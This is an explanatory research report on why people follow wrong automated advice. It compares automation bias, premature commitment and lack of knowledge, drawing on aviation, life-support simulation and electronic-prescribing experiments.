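# Automation bias, premature commitment or lack of knowledge: why people fail to override wrong automated advice

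## What are the three explanations for following wrong automated advice?

An automated decision aid monitors a situation and warns people about it or recommends what they should do. Pilots and doctors have used such aids for decades, and general-purpose AI now gives advice on almost any subject. The aids are usually right. When one is wrong, the user can often find out because other instruments or records contradict it. Yet people sometimes follow the wrong advice anyway, and there are three competing explanations. The first is automation bias, which means that people favour the aid's advice over better evidence. The second is premature commitment, which means that they formed a view of the system or the current case too early and never reconsidered it. The third is that they don't know enough to see that the advice is wrong.

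### An engine fire in a simulator

The standard example is a flight simulator study that Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani reported in 1992. Pilots faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist.

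Those percentages probably rest on very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, described a NASA simulation in which twelve crews from one major airline flew a short-haul trip of four legs. Each crew used a paper checklist, an electronic one that required them to acknowledge each completed item by hand, or an electronic one that marked completed items automatically. The overlap in authors and subject suggests, but does not prove, that the 1992 figures come from the same simulation. If they do, and the crews were split equally among the checklists, three out of four crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with one out of four with paper.

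A difference of that size could easily be luck. Suppose four of those eight crews would have made the error with either checklist. Of the 70 ways to pick those four, 34 give a split at least as lopsided as three to one, in either direction. So the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

It also leaves open what happened in the cockpit. Jovchevski and colleagues describe the pilots as disregarding the contrary indicators, but the percentages cannot show that, because a pilot who never looked at the gauges would be counted the same as one who looked and misunderstood them. The checklist may even have affected how the crew worked together rather than either pilot alone. In *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, Segal (1994) studied airline pilots using different versions of a new electronic checklist at the same NASA centre, and found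 that cockpit design affected how they cooperated. Segal argued that pilots learn a good deal by watching each other reach for controls, and that a compact, integrated layout can hide those movements. A colleague in such a cockpit has less chance to catch the mistake.

To override an automated recommendation is to act against it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as the pilots did when they shut down the healthy engine on the checklist's advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not announce it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and, with no alert, does not notice the aircraft drifting from its planned altitude, even though the altimeter shows it.

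Some researchers include causes in these definitions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, defined commission errors as following an automated directive without verifying it against other information, or despite contrary indications. That wording contains two theories about why people go wrong, and it doesn't obviously cover someone who checked carefully but did not understand the result. It is more useful to call following wrong automated advice a "commission error" whatever the cause.

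### Three pilots who make the same mistake

Automation bias, understood as a cause of errors, means letting automated advice stand in for seeking or weighing other evidence. Suppose a pilot shuts down an engine because a checklist tells her to, although the gauges point to the other engine. She may never have looked at the gauges, which is a checking failure. Skitka called this "short-circuited analysis". Or she may have looked at them and given them too little weight, which is discounting. Jovchevski and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call automation bias weak when people do not consult the contrary evidence, and strong when they know of it but follow the machine anyway.

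Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations in the experimental literature for why trained people leave automated advice unchecked or discount evidence against it. The first, which they call the cognitive-heuristic account, is that people try to save mental effort. Checking takes attention and the advice is usually right, so accepting it becomes a shortcut. The second, the overtrust account, is that people trust the system more than its reliability warrants, perhaps because they believe it judges better than they do. The cognitive-heuristic account fits failures to check, but it fits discounting less well, because a pilot who has already read the gauges has little effort left to save.

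A different pilot made up his mind too early. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who tested the idea in experiments, used the term premature cognitive commitment for a view that a person accepts uncritically on first exposure and does not reconsider when it later matters. Perhaps an instructor once mentioned that the new checklist was dependable. The pilot had no reason to question this at the time and has not reconsidered it since.

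He could also commit himself to the checklist's answer without having any particular opinion of the checklist. When the instruction appears, he assumes the fire is in that engine, and he then reads an unsteady gauge as confirmation. This extends Langer's idea, since the commitment forms within a single case, perhaps within seconds. In both versions, the order of events affects his decision. He might have decided differently on the same information if he had seen the gauges before the advice, or if he had first met the checklist on a day when it failed.

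The third explanation is a knowledge gap. A pilot may read every gauge and weigh the readings fairly, but still follow wrong advice because he cannot tell what the readings mean. He lacks the domain knowledge, the information about the case or the understanding of the system that he would need to see the error. Such gaps can easily arise in modern cockpits. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes displays that look simple but hide layers of information, whose meaning varies with the display mode and the configuration of the flight. To use them, a pilot must know which data are relevant and what would count as an inconsistency.

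The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, one of Mosier's examples, shows how important it can be to know what a displayed number means. Investigators believed that the pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in another mode, in which their setting of "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and it descended at almost exactly that rate until it hit a mountain. The pilots had entered the setting themselves, so this was not a commission error. They may have known the difference between the modes and only lost track of which one was active. But the number was in plain view, and reading it correctly could not help anyone who did not know what it stood for.

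Lack of knowledge could explain the 1992 result even though pilots with the paper checklist presumably knew as much about engines as pilots with a screen. Suppose that half of all pilots can read the gauges and always choose the right engine, while the other half cannot read them. With paper, the pilots who cannot read the gauges pick an engine at random, and the overall error rate is 25%. With wrong advice on a screen, those same pilots all follow it, and the error rate doubles to 50%, although nobody in this example prefers the machine to evidence they understand.

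Getting to 75% takes a different assumption. Suppose three-quarters of pilots cannot read the gauges. With the screen, all of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, but with paper only a third do, because the rest guess correctly or hold off. Ignorance alone then produces 25% with paper and 75% with the screen. There is no reason to think that real airline pilots are so badly informed, but an experimenter could not tell from the two percentages whether they were, and would have to find out separately what the pilots knew.

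### Two meanings of "automation bias"

The literature uses "automation bias" both for the errors and for their supposed cause. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment with airline-type cockpits and applies the term to the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experimental work, treats automation bias as a cause of such errors.

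The first usage includes a cause, so strictly applying the label requires evidence that people used the shortcut. Counting the wrong decisions and reporting the total as the amount of automation bias is much easier, but then saying that the pilots complied because of automation bias only restates that they complied. From here on, this report uses "commission error" and "omission error" for the errors, and "automation bias" only for the cause.

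Jovchevski and colleagues guard against applying the label "automation bias" too freely by requiring that the person had access to contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may be biased, but a pilot who follows it with no contrary evidence available is not. This requirement deals with people who lacked information about the case, but it helps less with a pilot who looks at the right gauge and does not understand it. The evidence is available to him in the sense that he can see it, and an observer who tracked his gaze might well conclude that he saw the warning and deferred to the machine. To classify him correctly, the observer would need to know whether he recognised that the reading contradicted the instruction.

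In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish automation bias from ignorance more directly, writing that the bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make crucial and even obvious errors. If the users were not knowledgeable, another explanation may be correct.

### Combinations, and cases that fit none of the three

The three explanations can all be true at once. A pilot who decided long ago that the checklist is reliable has no reason to look at the gauges, so premature commitment may lead to automation bias. Lack of knowledge can also be a reason to trust automation. Someone who cannot judge the engine's condition may sensibly rely on a system that usually can, and may keep relying on it after learning enough to do better.

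The results on trust suggest that the mix of explanations varies with the task. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, early work by Skitka's group found that a belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted compliance with recommendations that contradicted the available information. In a study from 2000, the group found only a weak relationship between that belief and commission errors. The group attributed the difference to the early experiment's design, which had put all the relevant data within easy reach. They argued that vigilance and effort matter more than beliefs about the machine when information is harder to get. If they are right, the same pilot might follow wrong advice out of trust when the data are within easy reach, but through a failure to check when they are not.

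Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts. This is evidence against lack of training as a complete explanation, although an expert on engines can know very little about how a new checklist produces its advice.

Some people follow wrong advice for reasons other than bias, commitment or ignorance. A first officer may see which engine is on fire but lack the authority to act against the captain. There may also be too little time to intervene. Segal quotes a captain whose cabin-altitude warning sounded at 35,000 feet. Before the captain could silence the horn and analyse the problem, the first officer had begun an emergency descent, as procedure required. The account does not establish that the warning was false. If it had been, we could not infer the captain's attitude to alarms from the failure to stop the descent in time.

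Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. Others have attributed the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets during the war in Gaza, to automation bias. Reports suggest that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, insofar as the analysts had no reasonable opportunity to verify the output, the resulting deaths are not due to automation bias but to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. This distinction places responsibility on the people who set the pace of work instead of attributing the deaths to the analysts' psychology.

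### Why the cause matters

The question has become more pressing as more people take advice from AI. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) calls automation bias the biggest risk of working with AI as a partner, and warns of commission and omission errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. They report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and describe these systems' abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

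Jaggedness could contribute to all three explanations. A run of excellent answers gives people a reason to stop checking and leaves a strong first impression. And a person who knows a task is easy cannot infer that the system will get it right.

Each cause needs a different remedy. If people are not checking, a designer can make them check, such as by requiring a pilot to confirm the gauge reading before the shutdown. Jovchevski and colleagues propose similar tools, which they call Reflection Machines and defeaters, to make accepting advice less automatic and prompt people to think again. If people commit too early, it may help to change the order of information, so that the pilot records a diagnosis before the advice appears. If people lack knowledge, they need better training or displays that explain what a reading means.

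A remedy for the wrong cause may do nothing. Sending a pilot back to a gauge he cannot interpret only delays him, and he has little time in an engine fire. A course on engine instruments does not help a pilot who already understands them but does not look. The advice on training is also hard to assess until these causes are separated. Kahn and colleagues include training among the ways to mitigate automation bias, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Part of that disagreement may be about how much improvement is enough. But training could also reduce the errors that come from ignorance without reducing the bias, and in a study that counts only wrong decisions, this would look like a success against automation bias.

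## Do operators fail to check the advice, or check it and discount what they find?

An experiment on whether people look at contrary evidence has to use evidence they would understand. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues came close to meeting this condition in their research programme for NASA in the 1990s. They gave students a task simple enough to learn in one sitting and told them in advance which instruments to believe.

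### Students who knew the gauges were right

In Skitka's first reported study, 80 undergraduates did a simplified flight task on a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol aligned with a moving target, which took the most constant attention. In another, they watched a map and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker. A third quarter showed gauges. When a gauge went into its red zone, the student had to press the matching button, and when three did so at once, a reset button. If the student didn't respond, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds.

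Half of the students also had an automated aid in the fourth quarter that announced these events and recommended what to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and recommended the wrong action for six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the six unannounced events, while students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Of the 39 students in this analysis, nine followed all six and only one followed none.

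A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this. The task required hardly any expertise, since a student only had to see that a gauge on the screen was in the red, and the unaided group almost always noticed. The instructions had covered what to do if the aid and a gauge disagreed, and when the experimenters questioned the aided students afterwards, all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. So a student who noticed a conflict knew to trust the gauge. Skitka adds that students tended to follow the aid's directive and press the wrong button even for the three-gauge event, which they had already handled correctly many times.

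Lack of skill may still account for a few of the errors. On the six unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing, even a wrong one. The 88 ordinary events required the correct response, and the unaided students gave it only 82% of the time. Some of the presses that matched a wrong directive could have been slips, but an 18% failure rate is too low to explain why students followed two-thirds of the wrong directives.

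The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average 81% for its announcements and 82% for its directives when each was 94% reliable. The report's correlations show that students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, although Skitka's text describes those with the most faith in the aid as erring least. The correlations don't establish that doubt prevented errors, since students who checked more often would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes. Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with agreeing that the aid allowed the student to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. This suggests that students had left the monitoring to the aid without thinking especially well of it.

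The aided students did not rely entirely on the aid. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group. Skitka remarks that the aided group's score almost exactly matched the aid's overall reliability of 88%. However, these students failed on about five of the 88 events where the aid was right, and offset these failures by responding correctly to between five and six of the 12 where it was wrong.

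### The computer and the gauges side by side

The missed events are easy to interpret as students watching the gauges less because they had an aid to announce problems. The wrong directives are harder to interpret, because a student who followed one might not have checked the gauge, or might have checked it and discounted the reading. To distinguish between these explanations, Skitka removed the need to check the gauge.

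Seventy students read a story, based on the 1992 engine-fire simulation, in which they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang, smelled smoke and found the aircraft hard to handle. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. After a short quiz to check that they understood the conflict, the students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story. The versions covered every combination of how often the computer was correct (90%, 80% or 50% of the time), how often the gauges were correct (the same three levels) and whether an airport was close by or far away.

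Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and –1 for following the gauges. Because the design was balanced, a student who cared only about reliability would average about zero. The group average was 0.01. Skitka then repeated the exercise with 69 students who imagined a warning about their car's engine (average –0.01) and 61 who imagined supervising a nuclear reactor (average 0.04). None of the three averages differed significantly from zero.

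An average of zero can hide strong preferences in opposite directions, and in the airliner study the scores did form two peaks, at –0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took these as a sign that some people favour computers and others favour gauges. But students may have used a favourite source only to break ties, which would be less worrying because they would not be discounting better evidence. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 versions. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer in every tie, would pick the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for an average of +0.33. A student who did the same but chose the gauges in every tie would average –0.33. These averages match the two peaks, though other patterns of choice can produce the same scores.

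Skitka compared the two kinds of study to argue that people fail to check the advice. In the flight task, students followed a fallible aid even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be perfect. If they did this because they gave more weight to whatever a computer displayed, students should also have favoured the computer in the stories, which put the gauge reading directly in front of them. They didn't, so Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had acted without looking for the other evidence. Skitka found this encouraging because a better display can help people who overlook information, whereas it would be very hard to help people who see it and dismiss it.

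This is an inference by elimination, since nobody recorded where the students in the flight task were looking. It also depends on the stories being a fair test of discounting, which they may not be. Operators are seldom given an accuracy percentage for each instrument. A pilot might discount a gauge because he overestimates the computer, and telling him that both are right 80% of the time prevents that mistake. Reading 18 versions of one story in which little changes except the percentages also gives students a strong hint that their answers should depend on the percentages. And students reading a story have no joystick to manage and no gauge that will reset in ten seconds. The scenario studies show that people can weigh two sources sensibly once someone else has found the evidence, pointed out the conflict and rated both sources, all of which a busy operator has to do alone.

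### A preference for doing something

The scenario studies also turned up a reason for following wrong advice that has little to do with computers, which is a preference for action. In the flight task, the aid always told students to act, while the gauges generally indicated no action or a different one. A student who followed the aid only because they preferred to act would have appeared to prefer its advice to the gauges.

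To test this, Skitka varied which source raised the alarm in the car and reactor stories. For half of the students, the computer reported a problem and the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges showed a problem and the computer reported none. The students tended to believe whichever source called for action. In the reactor study, students chose a shutdown 68% of the time when the computer recommended one and 69% of the time when the gauges indicated one (converted from average scores of 0.36 and –0.38), so the source of the warning made almost no difference.

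The preference depended on the stakes. Drivers who learned of possible engine trouble in a safe neighbourhood tended to pull over, even when the warning came from the less reliable source. In a dangerous neighbourhood, they had no clear preference between stopping and driving on. Reactor supervisors favoured a shutdown more strongly when an overheating core could release radioactivity than when it posed no threat to health.

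Skitka calls this an action bias, but much of it could be ordinary caution. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports that the core is overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show that it isn't. If their errors are independent and the initial chance of overheating was 50%, the chance that the core is overheating is still 31% (0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9)). A supervisor who cuts off some electricity for a few hours to avoid a 31% risk of releasing radioactivity is not irrational. Real reactors overheat much less often than that, but the story gave the students no other starting probability.

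Some of the 3.92 commission errors in the flight task may therefore have come from a preference for action rather than any special regard for automation, since an unnecessary button press probably seemed harmless. That preference can't explain the missed events, where the students did nothing when they should have acted. It also doesn't help explain the responses to the 1992 engine fire, where the checklist and the gauges both indicated a shutdown, but of different engines.

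### Looking but not seeing

Recording what people look at is a more direct way to tell a failure to check from discounting. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Engineering students had to diagnose and repair faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supply. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The computer's log therefore showed which evidence a student had opened before accepting an automated diagnosis.

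Earlier work with this system had supported Skitka's conclusion. Bahner, Manzey and others published two experiments in 2008. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other, 75% did. According to Manzey and colleagues, those participants generally hadn't verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority made the error after checking everything necessary.

In the first 2012 experiment, however, most of the students who followed wrong advice had made the necessary checks. Forty-two students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 worked without one. The experimenters had trained and tested all of them on the faults, and had warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Seven of these had skipped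 part of the necessary check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

The students who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Before the wrong diagnosis, the two groups had not differed in how long they spent on each reading. Manzey and colleagues proposed that the second group had looked at the readings without taking them in. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at.

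A student who did not understand the readings might also have gone through them at the usual pace. But 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so people with this training were well able to do it. There is also no sign that the students who used the aid had grown rusty while the others kept practising. When the experimenters took the aid away in the last part of the experiment, these students diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster.

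In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling all the readings they had checked.

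So the log showed only one clear case of discounting among 11 errors, which supports Skitka's view that discounting is rare. But of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in either experiment, 16 had opened all the evidence they needed, so the two experiments do not support the view that people go wrong mainly because they don't look. These 16 students did check, so "checking failure" is the wrong term for them. "Discounting" is also wrong for most of them, because it implies that they knew what the evidence was.

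Three of the four students with faulty recall reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. It had actually been much lower. Perhaps they barely registered the number and later filled in what they expected. Or perhaps they had already accepted the diagnosis when they opened the reading and saw what it had led them to expect, which would be commitment to the answer. A questionnaire given after the decision can't show which happened, even if it comes only moments later.

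In the 1998 experiment with airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots, when describing how they had reached their decisions, were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been present. An interviewer who relied on such an account would conclude that the pilot had checked and had found support for the automation. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. However, the experimenters' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the difference may be due to the kind of pilot who feels accountable.

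### Medical students and prescription alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to enter prescriptions for nine fictional patients. For each patient, one of the listed medicines was clearly unsafe. Sometimes the software correctly warned about it, sometimes there were no alerts, and sometimes the software missed it and warned about a safe medicine instead. A standard drug reference was available on screen throughout. As in Skitka's flight task, participants were told in advance which source to trust if the two disagreed, in this case the reference over the alerts.

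Students failed to catch the unsafe medicine 49% of the time with no alerts, and 78% of the time when they had software that failed to flag it. False alarms had an even larger effect. Students left out a safe medicine 64% of the time when an alert wrongly flagged it, compared with 7% with no alerts.

Lack of knowledge is a bigger concern here than in the flight task, because the students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions on their own and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. But lack of knowledge alone would not make them do worse when the software gives no alert. They caught 51% of the unsafe medicines without the alert software and only 22% when the software failed to flag them, so they missed more than half of those they could have caught on their own.

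The evidence from the false alarms is less clear. A student who knew nothing about the medicine would also have prescribed it, because it was on the list, so the 7% figure doesn't prove that the students knew it was safe. When an alert appears, that student sees information that sounds relevant and knows nothing that contradicts it. The student could check the alert by opening the drug reference, so it matters how many students did.

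*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), a later study by the same group, examined this further. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, medical students were less likely to consult references when they had alerts, even when the alerts were wrong. This is the checking failure that Skitka had inferred. It can also make a small knowledge gap serious, because a student who doesn't know a drug can get by if she looks it up, but not if she thinks the alert makes that unnecessary.

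### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes most automation bias to attention, along with complacency, the term researchers use for poor monitoring of an automated process. Operators have limited attention to divide among several tasks, so they give less of it to a task that an aid handles well. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the habit grows stronger. Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each piece of good advice adds to trust and reduces the effort put into checking, and they compare it to "learned carelessness". An operator may then stop opening the readings, or may keep opening them out of habit but not take them in while thinking about something else, so the account covers both kinds of failure.

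On this account, omission and commission errors have much the same cause, which was also Skitka's conclusion. It explains why telling people to check may not be enough, since they can look at the information without taking it in. It also fits how checking declined in the first life-support experiment. Over time, students stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, though they still opened nearly all the necessary ones. They skipped steps mainly on the hardest faults, where a full check required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. The students who skipped most of these steps had the most automated aid, which carried out the repair for them.

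The evidence that attention moves to other tasks is less consistent. In the life-support simulation, students with the most automated aid immediately became better at a side task, remembering to record carbon dioxide levels every minute. In Skitka's flight task, students with the aid did not track significantly better with the joystick than students without it, and they found the work just as difficult. If they gave the gauges less attention, it isn't clear what they attended to instead.

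Lyell and colleagues expected students to rely on the alerts more when they were interrupted or given more complicated cases, but found that neither increased reliance. This is only weak evidence against the attention account, because the complicated cases were barely harder than the simple ones even for students without alerts, and an interrupted student could see from the half-finished order on the screen where to resume. However, prescribing is closer to a single task than flying is, so these results suggest that people will let an alert replace their own checking even when little else competes for their attention. Many researchers had thought that automation bias occurs only when people are doing several tasks at once.

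### When people know the advice comes from an AI

People sometimes form their own judgement and then abandon it for a machine's, which inattention cannot explain. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions under uncertainty that affected their own payoffs and those of other people. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led them to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information they had about the situation and their own assessment, often harming their own interests and sometimes those of others.

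This is much closer to discounting than anything in Skitka's scenarios, although in both cases people had the contrary evidence in front of them. One likely reason for the difference is that Skitka's scenarios told the students how reliable the computer was. People who receive advice from an AI without such a figure have to estimate its quality, and they may base that estimate mainly on the label "AI". If the label makes them expect too much, they will give the advice too much weight, even if they would have used explicit percentages correctly.

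The alternative to the advice was also different. In the scenarios, students chose between a computer and a set of gauges. Both are machines, so a belief that machines judge more objectively than people would give students no reason to prefer either, and Skitka's design would not have detected it. In the AI experiment, participants chose between the advice and their own judgement, so that belief could affect the decision.

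Skitka's students also imagined a flight computer in the 1990s, whereas participants in the newer experiment had probably heard a lot about what AI can do. The newer experiment involved real incentives and other people, and it isn't settled how well the label's effect carries over to other versions of the task. A useful test would be to repeat the engine-fire story without the percentages, telling some students that the recommendation came from an AI and others that it came from an ordinary warning system. If the students told it came from an AI turned off engine 1 more often, it could not be because they had failed to look at the gauges.

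## Can a first impression of a system stop people from questioning it later?

A pilot who once accepted that a checklist is dependable and never reconsidered that belief could be misled every time he uses the checklist. Langer's evidence that people hold on to such beliefs came from experiments that did not involve automation.

### Accepting what seems irrelevant

In two experiments reported in 1981, Benzion Chanowitz and Ellen Langer taught people about a perceptual deficit, leading some to think the information was irrelevant to them and giving others a reason to consider it. They later told the participants that they had the deficit. After this supposed diagnosis, the people who had thought the information irrelevant performed worse.

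Langer's later book *Mindfulness* (1989) describes how this might happen. A person who has no reason to think critically about a piece of information, perhaps because it seems irrelevant, accepts it at face value. The impression then "settles unobtrusively into our minds" as something already known, until a similar sight or sound calls it up again. By then it may matter a great deal, but most people use it without asking whether they should have believed it.

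In Langer's theory, whether people become committed to a first impression depends on whether they had a reason to think about the information when they first received it. Two people could hear the same facts and only one of them become committed.

The deficit experiments fit this theory, but surprise could also explain their results. A diagnosis is probably more upsetting to someone who had ruled it out, and upset people may do badly on tests. Another important difference from working with automation is that the participants had little chance to compare what they had heard with experience, whereas an operator sees what a system does every day.

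### From Langer to the cockpit

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, connected Langer's theory to aviation. Pilots and investigators had long blamed accidents on complacency. Singh and colleagues distinguished a complacent attitude from complacent behaviour. A pilot may be overconfident about automation for years without harm, and the attitude may affect performance only when combined with conditions such as fatigue, heavy workload or unfamiliar equipment. Langer had named routine, repetition and extremes of workload as conditions that foster premature commitment, and all of these can occur in an automated cockpit.

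Their example was a pilot who skips certain items on a takeoff checklist for years without incident, until one of the skipped items has a fault. This example goes beyond Langer's theory. Her participants accepted a claim without testing it, but each of the pilot's many uneventful takeoffs was weak evidence that skipping the items is safe. The pilot may have thought about the matter and reached the wrong conclusion because faults are rare.

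Singh and colleagues also quoted an incident report by an airline captain. Air traffic control had told the crew to cross a certain point at 24,000 feet, and the flight computer was managing the descent. When the captain entered a new cruising altitude and speed, the computer dropped the crossing instruction. Neither pilot had opened the page that would have shown this, and the aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain thought that confidence in the computer had made the crew "moderately complacent". But the captain may also not have known that the new entry would cancel the instruction. And even if the crew were overconfident, their confidence could have come from long experience of a computer that worked.

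### Constant and changing reliability

The main experiment behind the commitment account varied how consistently automation performed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system caught either nine or 14 of every 16 malfunctions throughout (56.25% or 87.5% reliability). For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

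After about 20 minutes, the participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose automation had changing reliability. Prinzel (2002) adds in a NASA report, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, that people did equally poorly at both constant levels. The changing automation averaged about 72% reliability, between the two constant levels, so its overall failure rate can't explain why people monitored it better.

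Prinzel applied Langer's theory to this result. Automation that always performs the same way reinforces the first impression, while a change in performance could prompt people to reconsider. But the report attributes the poor monitoring to either premature commitment or trust in the automation, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The 56.25% group is a problem for the commitment account. The automation missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, so anyone who decided early that it was dependable did so despite plenty of evidence to the contrary. If they had decided it was undependable, sticking to that view should have made them more watchful. Perhaps they committed to a routine, such as glancing at the engine display every so often, and never adjusted it. But that habit of attention needn't involve any uncritical belief about the system.

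Ordinary learning can explain why changing reliability helped. Once people can predict how often the automation will fail, checking it again teaches them little, but if its performance keeps changing, they have to keep checking to know how reliable it is. However, learning doesn't easily explain the results of the 56.25% group, because people who have learned that a system misses almost half of all malfunctions should watch it more closely than people who have learned it misses one in eight.

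That difficulty may not be real, because with 40 people divided among the conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two constant levels. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarise the same experiment differently, writing that complacency was greatest when reliability was both high and constant. They also cite another 1993 study, by May and others, in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although still fewer than when they did the task manually. That result is roughly what one would expect if people learn how good a system is and adjust their monitoring, but not enough.

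Participants in the 1993 experiment caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not reliability was constant. They had the same opportunity to form a first impression, so any commitment they formed was not enough to stop them from monitoring. This fits the attention account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, because no other task competed for their attention. The delay of about 20 minutes fits a gradual shift of attention at least as well as it fits a belief adopted at the start, although Langer's theory allows repetition to strengthen a belief.

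### Do people change their minds after a failure?

We would expect people who are committed to a system to be slow to change their minds when it fails. Prinzel describes a 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in which participants did a simulated air traffic control task for two hours. An automated aid advised some of them on avoiding collisions, and it failed twice, once early and once late. The participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. They may have become more suspicious of the aid or better at the task, but they showed no sign of growing more complacent.

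Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether they had seen it fail before. They found that failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than correct recommendations did.

A sensible learner would also lose trust sharply after a failure, so the reaction need not be an emotional one. Suppose an operator thinks that an aid is either 99% or 80% reliable. A correct recommendation is 1.24 times as likely from the better aid (0.99 / 0.80), while a wrong one is 20 times as likely from the worse aid (0.20 / 0.01). It would therefore take about 14 correct recommendations to offset one failure. By the same reasoning, an operator who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations should keep some confidence in the aid after one failure, and doing so wouldn't show a refusal to reconsider.

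### Measuring complacency with questionnaires

Singh and colleagues tried to measure people's attitudes toward automation with their Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. It includes 16 scored statements, such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." They gave it to 139 students, 44 of whom completed it again three months later. The scores were very stable, with a coefficient of 0.87.

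One would expect a commitment to be stable, but the scale measures how much people like automation, not how they came to like it. A student who trusts cash machines after years of correct withdrawals could get the same score as one who has never thought about them, although only the second student's view would be premature in Langer's sense.

The evidence that the scores predict behaviour is also limited. Singh (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, reports an experiment with 24 people who weren't pilots. Monitoring was again worse when reliability was constant. Among people who scored high on the scale, the score had a correlation of –0.42 with the rate at which they detected failures. If half of the 24 counted as high scorers, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in six.

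A later NASA study of 40 students seems to fit the commitment account better. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, reports that students with high scores monitored the automation worse than the others, but only when its reliability was constant. Perhaps these students began with a favourable view of automation and kept it unless a change in its performance made them reconsider.

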